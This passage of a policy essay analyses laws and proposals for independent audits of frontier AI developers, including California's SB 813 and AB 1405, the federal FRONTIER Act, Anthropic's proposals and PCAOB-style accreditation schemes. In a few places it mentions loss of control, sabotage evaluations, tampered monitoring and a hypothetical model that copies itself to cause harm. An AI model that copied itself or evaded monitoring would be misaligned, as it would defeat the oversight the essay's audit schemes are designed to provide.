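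This is a serious objection to an immediate mandate. But auditors are unlikely to invest in training and methods until someone has to hire them, so a legislature that waits for a mature profession could wait indefinitely. A law can avoid this by starting the audit duty several years later, as Illinois did to a modest extent, and using the interval to qualify auditors.

California enacted one audit duty in 2026, for companion chatbots. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires operators to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits of their compliance with the law. No other state requires either of chatbot operators, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation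 can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. An operator that ignores a critical audit therefore risks more than a frontier developer does in Illinois, where only the attorney general can sue.

### Designating verifiers: SB 813

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither makes a frontier developer hire one.

SB 813 creates a status called independent verification organization (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending or removing it. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An applicant must also submit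 the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any particular company.

The law states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

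Early drafts gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

Removing the presumption was probably wise, because the presumption would have given developers the same reason to pick a lenient certifier that makers of other products have when testing is compulsory. Without it, though, fewer developers may hire an IVO at all.

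The bill also changed in response to business objections. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to do this for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. Instead of creating a commission, the enacted law requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

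Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members so that no branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author agreed, but the commission was later dropped, so the concession had no effect. An agency under the governor now sets the criteria alone, though it must report the working groups' findings to the legislature.

### Registering auditors: AB 1405

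AB 1405 sets less demanding requirements for a larger group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The child-safety audits of chatbots seem to fit this definition.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and submits contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency does not have to check whether the auditor is competent, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must include their state registration number in advertisements, and a client could still mistake it for proof of competence.

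Once registered, an auditor may not review its own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Its team must together have the skills for the job. It must keep its evidence for ten years and give the client a report on what it found, what it could not examine and how the client could fix any deficiencies.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client in the 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can write a favourable report and ask the client for a job as soon as the audit ends.

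The agency relies on complaints to find bad auditors. Anyone can report misconduct through its website, and auditing firms are not allowed to punish employees who do so. The agency can then investigate, remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. But the audit report goes to the client, which has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also depends on outsiders' tips, but those tips concern products that anyone can buy and test. Few people outside an AI developer could tell that an audit of its internal controls was poor.

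The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its standards for reports and independence if they follow their profession's rules on independence, competence and due care. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them and can take away their licences. Accountants also have long experience of auditing clients who pay them. Their professional standards require competence, but the board will need AI expertise to recognise when an accountant lacks it.

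The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. It had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in a 2025 letter, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

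SB 813 partly addresses the concern about conflicting rules. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and accept an audit done for a similar purpose if it meets California's requirements. The greater problem for frontier developers at present is a gap between state laws. Illinois requires audits but does not qualify the auditors, and California does not require frontier developers to use the auditors it qualifies.

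### Virginia and Connecticut

WilmerHale counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia, but those two states are not as far along as that suggests.

Virginia ordered a study instead of licensing IVOs. The original bill would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for an IVO licence, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026). The version that passed required the legislature's technology commission to evaluate the idea and report by 1 November 2026. If the commission recommended such a system, it also had to consider whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run it, according to the text published by the Virginia Legislative Information System. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813, reports that the bill passed 84–14 in one chamber and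 40–0 in the other.

In June 2026 Connecticut's governor announced that he had signed a broad technology law (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five outside verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A research institute would then evaluate the pilot.

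A pilot could produce evidence that a study cannot, but only if someone checks the verifiers' work. If a second team repeated some of their assessments without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, Connecticut would learn whether paid verifiers favour their clients. Only asking participants whether they were satisfied would not show this, because both the verifiers and the companies they passed are likely to say they were.

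### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a federal system that combines compliance audits with licensed assessors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. As introduced, the bill has separate requirements for large and very large frontier developers.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
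|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Main question | Has the developer complied with the act? | Has it followed its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
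| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent, independent third party | A competent, independent third party | An IVO with a federal licence |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including its rules on payment, financial interests and access. The IVO assessment goes further, because the IVO must judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough as well as whether the developer keeps its promises. The assessment also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Concern about such models led to the embedded evaluations of autumn 2026. But a developer does not need an IVO's approval to release a model, so the assessment is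 continuing supervision rather than a pre-release test.

IVO reports would be harder to suppress than audit reports. The IVO must send each one to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and describe any limits on what it could see. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If new information invalidates an earlier finding that a developer's safeguards were acceptable, the IVO must report again within seven days. It must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

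The developer publishes a redacted version of each report. If federal officials or a participating state's attorney general think it has redacted too much, they can ask the department to review the redactions against the full text. METR's agreements, by contrast, give no public authority the power to decide that a developer has redacted too much.

### How IVOs would gain and lose a licence

An applicant for a federal licence must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections, and who will do the work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may approve the application only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

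The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it broke the act's other rules for IVOs. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the IVO verified a model that turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

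This last rule makes it risky for an IVO to be lenient. It could also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness in every report, since a warning protects the licence even if the danger is remote. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to see which five matter. Regulators could reduce this problem by judging IVOs on how sensibly they rank dangers as well as on whether they miss any.

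The Under Secretary can in effect back-check an IVO by ordering an extra assessment to reproduce or validate its findings. The bill does not specify how often this should happen. Unless it must recheck a fixed share of assessments, as in the Gujarat trial, a busy department might recheck almost none.

### Payment, immunity and the standard of safety

The developer hires its own IVO. The bill prohibits any payment for the compliance audit that depends on the result, but the section on IVO assessments has no such rule, nor any rule on who pays. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding. The Under Secretary could use those regulations to prohibit fees that depend on results, and perhaps to limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client.

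An IVO would likely depend on a single client because so few developers would be large enough to need one. If five companies met the threshold and an IVO worked for two of them at equal fees, losing either would cost it half its assessment income. In such a market, an IVO would find it hard to meet the requirement of independence from the AI industry unless someone other than the developer set its fee or appointed it. The bill does at least require Congress's audit office to report every year on the IVO market and any threats to IVOs' independence.

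The bill also limits when victims of a catastrophe can sue a licensed IVO that assessed the model involved. They can sue only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and the department's rules cannot be found to have committed such misconduct.

A good argument for limiting liability is that a catastrophe could cause damage far beyond any IVO's assets, and the prospect of such claims could deter competent organisations from applying. Suing a careless certifier for damages can also be slow, as TÜV Rheinland's long litigation over PIP's implants shows. But under near-total immunity, a merely negligent IVO would owe victims nothing. Its main financial risk would be losing its licence, so deterrence would depend on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke it. The Under Secretary may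 be reluctant to do so when there are few IVOs, as European regulators can be when notified bodies are scarce.

The hardest part of an IVO's job would be applying the bill's safety standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is likely to bring $100 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of the disaster is below 10%. If the IVO's experts think the chance is between 0.1% and 20%, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $200 billion, and they can justify either passing or failing the model.

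Such a standard also lets a developer defend a dangerous model by predicting large profits or medical discoveries, and experts in cybersecurity or biology are not well qualified to judge those predictions. Cotra's objection that the science is immature applies strongly here. The IVO's description of the evidence and safeguards may be more useful than its verdict.

The timetable is also uncertain. The department has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers must hire an IVO within a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department licensed such an IVO a year later, developers would have until 1 January 2029. If no suitable applicant appeared, developers would never have to hire an IVO.

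### Emergency orders and state laws

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not require approval before release. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

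This would be the executive branch's only way to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. Officials could no longer use export controls instead, a step a developer might fear after the events of June 2026. They would also have to give written reasons.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. This could block Illinois's audits, though the word "new" leaves open whether the bill covers existing laws. California's chatbot audits would probably survive because the bill exempts laws that protect minors. AB 1405 also has a reasonable chance of surviving because it places its duties on auditors rather than developers.

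For companies, one national rule would answer the Business Software Alliance's complaint about fragmentation. The trade-off is less clear for people worried about AI risk. The federal compliance audit would replace most of what Illinois requires and carry larger penalties, and the bill would add the IVO assessment, which has no equivalent in Illinois. But if the federal system proved weak, states could no longer add stronger rules of this kind. For example, the bill would probably prevent a state from assigning auditors at random after seeing developers choose lenient ones.

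### Anthropic's alternatives

Anthropic's proposals have varied in strength. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Models would then have to pass a test before release, which none of the American laws and bills described above would require.

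In a policy framework published alongside his essay, which the California committee quotes, Anthropic called for regular reviews by evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluators would be free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. Anthropic also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from government money or a common fund.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

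Dropping the licence requirement would let evaluators start work sooner and avoid the risk that a federal department approves too few of them, or favours those it finds politically convenient. But under the FRONTIER Act, the main check on a lenient IVO is the threat of losing its licence. Without that threat, a developer could keep hiring an evaluator whose previous assessments had proved worthless.

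The two bills also differ on emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model immediately and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would first have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this protection, and had learned from its forced withdrawals in June why a developer might need it. The court requirement would guard against arbitrary orders, but a model that can copy itself or help with a cyberattack could do its damage before the government had prepared its case.

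## Proposals for accrediting AI evaluators

In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised the White House to hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. California does not have to publish its criteria for AI verifiers until 2028, so for now each company will decide for itself whether its auditor is qualified.

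People who sell audits have objected to this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. Both writers work in an industry that could profit from accreditation rules, but they describe the same problem that arises when a lenient laboratory takes customers from a strict one.

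### The model of financial auditing

Several proposals for AI borrow from financial auditing, in which private firms check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

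Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now makes the choice instead of the managers. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers and inspects audit firms, writes standards for audits, and can fine or ban firms. Listed companies must pay a fee to fund it, so no audit firm can punish it by withholding money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

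CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) describes how the PCAOB inspects audit firms. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's finished audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. By law, the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, and it issues more than 150 a year. This is a closer check than the British accreditor UKAS made of the laboratory that tested cladding, because PCAOB inspectors examine finished work as well as procedures.

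Financial audits still fail, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed years after the American reforms. The paper adds that auditors sometimes follow procedures but miss larger problems, and that the public expects an audit to rule out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

### The accounting overseer under pressure

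In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. In June 2026 the new chair outlined plans to overhaul the inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). The board also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports.

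Two months later the PCAOB published much better results for the four largest firms. Its inspectors had found serious gaps in the evidence for 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in the 2022 and 2023 cycles. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 17%. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the fall is too large to be chance and that all four firms are unlikely to have improved so much at once. It suggests that the PCAOB or the SEC may have removed findings after firms complained. The final reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The PCAOB also published no study explaining the improvement, though it had published one the year before. This is suspicious but far from proof. The fall could also have come from inspectors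 picking different kinds of audits, and the draft reports that could settle the matter are confidential.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for accrediting AI evaluators. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, a company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. Some of these organisations would gain work if developers had to buy audits.

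An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that developed it. The company may run many models, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, or protect its public product well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company and state how far readers can rely on the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

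| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside tests of one system and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
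| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' inner workings, internal records and staff | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
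| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

On this scale, TÜV Rheinland's audits of the breast-implant maker PIP would probably have counted as limited assurance, because the auditors mostly trusted the company's paperwork. A certificate stating this level would have warned surgeons that nobody had ruled out fraud.

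The levels describe how thorough an audit was, so an auditor could complete an AAL-3 audit and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. The distinction makes sense for experts, but customers may well mistake a high level for a good result, and developers would have a strong incentive to advertise it as one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and internal data. But METR mainly studied how fast the company's research was accelerating, a much narrower question than how well the company manages risk.

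### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. The nonprofit would write standards for government approval, accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, similar to Gujarat's back-checks.

The rules on independence become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor would mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors would need accreditation, income from a range of clients, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit, and the overseer would receive the unredacted reports.

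At the two levels that are feasible now, developers could still choose and pay their auditors, though under standard contract terms meant to make it harder to shop for a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues call this arrangement risky and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but they recommend none because they found little evidence about which works. Their caution is understandable, but it leaves auditors with a financial reason to favour the developers who hire them in the audits that companies are about to buy.

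### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own auditors. Developers that opt in would pay fees to finance the system, which is also meant to help new audit firms enter the market.

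As in the Gujarat trial, auditors would have much less reason to please the companies they audit.

The clearinghouse's weak point is that developers can decline to join. Those with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out, and a developer that dislikes its auditor might threaten to leave. Governments could make membership more valuable through their purchasing rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and a government could also require that the auditor come through the clearinghouse. This would not affect companies that sell nothing to the government, so a compulsory fee and compulsory auditor assignment would be more reliable.

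Assignment also works best with a large pool of evaluators. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and one has a conflict of interest, the clearinghouse must choose between the other two, and the developer may already know both well.

### A common fund

A pooled industry fund could start without a new law. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $20 billion a year would pay $10 million, enough for perhaps ten AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate. According to interface, a European think tank, outside assessments would cost the few largest developers very little.

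The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and no assessor could work on the same company beyond a set period. At first, assessors would qualify by showing a record of testing and good internal security. Once standards exist, recognised accreditors would decide who qualifies. The proposal also includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

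One objection is that the industry as a whole would still control the money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would bring together the founding members and provide the first funds. No single company could reward a lenient assessor, but together they might prefer a fund that hires lenient ones. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. That should help with day-to-day decisions, but members who can stop contributing will always have some influence, and it is hard to see how a voluntary fund could punish one of them for retaliating. The PCAOB's funding is more secure because listed companies cannot refuse to pay its fee.

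### Competing licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for what she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The government checks the results and withdraws licences from regulators that fail.

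Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* similarly argues for a marketplace of assurance providers that ties their work to real-world outcomes and rewards rigour and better methods. The independent verification organizations in California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act come from this thinking. The approach is attractive because a private verifier can adopt a new test in a week, while a regulator may need a year to change a rule. Competition also gives verifiers a reason to find cheaper ways of detecting the same danger.

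But verifiers can also compete by being lenient, as vehicle inspection stations appear to do. Supporters reply that the government would revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients cause harm. This works when harms are frequent enough to count, but it is a poor check on rare catastrophes. Suppose a good verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a bad one's have a 1% chance. After ten years, the bad verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the good one. A government that waited for outcomes would usually not identify the bad verifier before a disaster, so it would have to inspect the verifiers' work, as the PCAOB does with auditors.

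| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | The company's independent directors | The company | The PCAOB registers audit firms | The PCAOB and the SEC |
| Brundage and colleagues | The developer, at least at lower levels | The developer at first; another source from AAL-3 | An accreditation programme under the new overseer | The overseer |
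| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Developers, with some philanthropy | The fund at first, accreditors later | The fund, by no longer hiring an assessor |
| Competing verifiers | The developer | The developer | The government | The government, by revoking a licence |

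### Anthropic's framework and the aviation analogy

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, combines parts of these designs. It proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Each developer would choose its evaluator, but Anthropic suggests exploring options under which the developer would not have to pay the evaluator directly and the government could withdraw a bad evaluator's licence. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

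In the accompanying essay, Amodei likens AI to cars and drugs as well as aircraft, and wants a regulator modelled on the FAA, which he calls the best analogy "at least at the current stage". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, mocked the idea as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

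Kahn's reply shows that regulation doesn't have to ruin an industry, but it doesn't show that this kind of regulation would suit AI. The analogy also doesn't settle who would do the testing. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would soon face the same pressure to delegate as the FAA.

### Too few auditors, and too many ties

All these designs need qualified evaluators, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo between 15 and 20, while Britain's government institute had more than 100 technical staff. If continuous oversight took 30 full-time auditors per company, the six companies in the White House agreement would need 180 auditors, a large part of that workforce.

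Governments have known about the skills shortage for some time. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, called for more investment in training. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology department, lists a lack of skills among the market's main problems.

Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, letting accounting and security firms team up with specialist evaluators, and giving people without accreditation limited roles under a lead auditor. As they suggest, this would probably be enough for AAL-1 audits. For higher levels, setting strict requirements too quickly could create a queue like the one for Europe's notified bodies, but low requirements would produce worthless audits.

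The available experts often come from the companies they would audit. Many hold shares in private developers and cannot easily sell them. Excluding all of them would shrink the pool too much, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and make everyone else disclose theirs. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical task. These are reasonable compromises, though a specialist who does most of the difficult testing can influence a report without leading the audit.

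Some reformers also have financial ties to the AI industry. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but their wealth may depend on how well the companies do.

Another common safeguard is a cap on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically 10% or 15% in other fields. Under a 10% cap, an auditor needs at least ten clients. There may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor, so the auditor would need either a higher cap or other work, such as auditing smaller AI companies.

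### Accrediting before the methods are settled

An accreditor normally checks whether a laboratory can apply an accepted method. For frontier AI, evaluators often disagree about which threats to test for, how to score the results and what counts as dangerous. Accreditation could therefore reward well-run procedures that miss the real risks. It could also keep an early method as the standard, and developers would learn to pass that test without making their models safer.

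Brundage and colleagues respond that an overseer should fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. It could also measure whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This is a good way to find careless auditors, but auditors can agree and still be wrong. Laboratories on two continents agreed that Volkswagen's cars were clean because they all ran the standard emissions test. An overseer should therefore also reward auditors who find problems that the usual tests miss.

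Accreditation cannot fix an audit that tests for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring audits as too narrow in scope to change what employers did. The warning applies to several proposals for frontier AI, which concentrate on catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues do include harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but those are harder to measure than a model's ability to write working attack code.

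### Room for unaccredited critics

Large accounting firms can afford accreditation more easily than a five-person research group. If laws or contracts recognise only accredited auditors, developers may also find it easier to dismiss those without accreditation. OSHA's old rules similarly shut out competitors by naming only two laboratories.

Politics could narrow the field of evaluators further. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. An accreditor can fairly ask where an evaluator's funding comes from, but it could also use that question to exclude a group whose findings the government or the industry dislikes.

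The best reply is to require accreditation only for seeing confidential information or signing an official audit, and to leave anyone free to test public models and publish the results. That freedom means little if developers can suspend researchers' accounts or sue them for testing safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for good-faith researchers who disclose flaws responsibly.

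Some critics will prefer to stay outside any accreditation scheme. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten the group's existence. A group in that position has less access but can be blunter than an evaluator that needs to be invited back.

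### The security of model access

Every additional auditor gives thieves another possible way to steal a model. A stolen model can run without any of the developer's safeguards, so a leak during an audit could cause more harm than the audit prevents. Competitors that share an auditor may also worry that their secrets will pass from one to the other.

A developer can have auditors work on its premises, as Anthropic did with METR. It can also limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, as companies already do when they examine each other's secrets before a merger. A more ambitious method is to run the tests inside protected hardware, so that the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial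 use.

These measures considerably weaken the security objection. But they also let the developer control the building, the computers and who is admitted, so the overseer would need to hear from auditors who think the developer is using security as an excuse.

### Keeping the overseer independent of the government

The PCAOB's recent history is the strongest argument against copying it. An overseer that can discipline auditors needs legal authority, and whoever grants that authority can replace its members or cut its budget. AI developers are wealthy and politically important, so a government might weaken the overseer to help them, or use it against a company it dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have newly constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That warning also weakens the case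 for the federal clearinghouse the federation proposes.

The proposal is to leave the audits to private firms and have Congress give federal bodies a role in overseeing them. Political appointees would not conduct the audits, but they could still influence which auditors are accredited and which developer each one audits. Assigning auditors at random under a published procedure would limit their influence over the assignments.

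Brundage and colleagues propose giving the overseer several sources of money and letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. This would make it harder for one government to capture the overseer. However, the United States seems unlikely to let other countries choose people who may see the secrets of its most valuable companies, and China seems unlikely to accept an overseer based in Washington.

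Mandatory publication may be the most practical protection. Outsiders noticed the sudden improvement in the accounting firms' results because the law requires the PCAOB to publish every inspection report. They could not find out why the results had improved, because the same law keeps firms' challenges to draft findings secret. An AI overseer could publish any finding that its board removed, along with the reason, and withhold only details that would endanger security.

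### How AI models differ from physical products

A boiler can stay much the same for years after an inspector approves it, but developers change AI systems constantly, for example by giving a model a new tool, relaxing a filter or altering its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluators have also found providers switching to a weaker version of a model without notice when the providers' computers were overloaded.

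A test result can stop being valid when the product changes. Kingspan, for example, changed the chemistry of its insulation but kept relying on the old fire test. AI models have the same problem, and the main difference is that they change faster. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that specify the model version and safeguards they cover and lapse automatically when something important changes. Automated checks of a model's outputs could detect some changes that a developer fails to report. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a certificate, and a strict rule could leave auditors with little time for anything but renewals.

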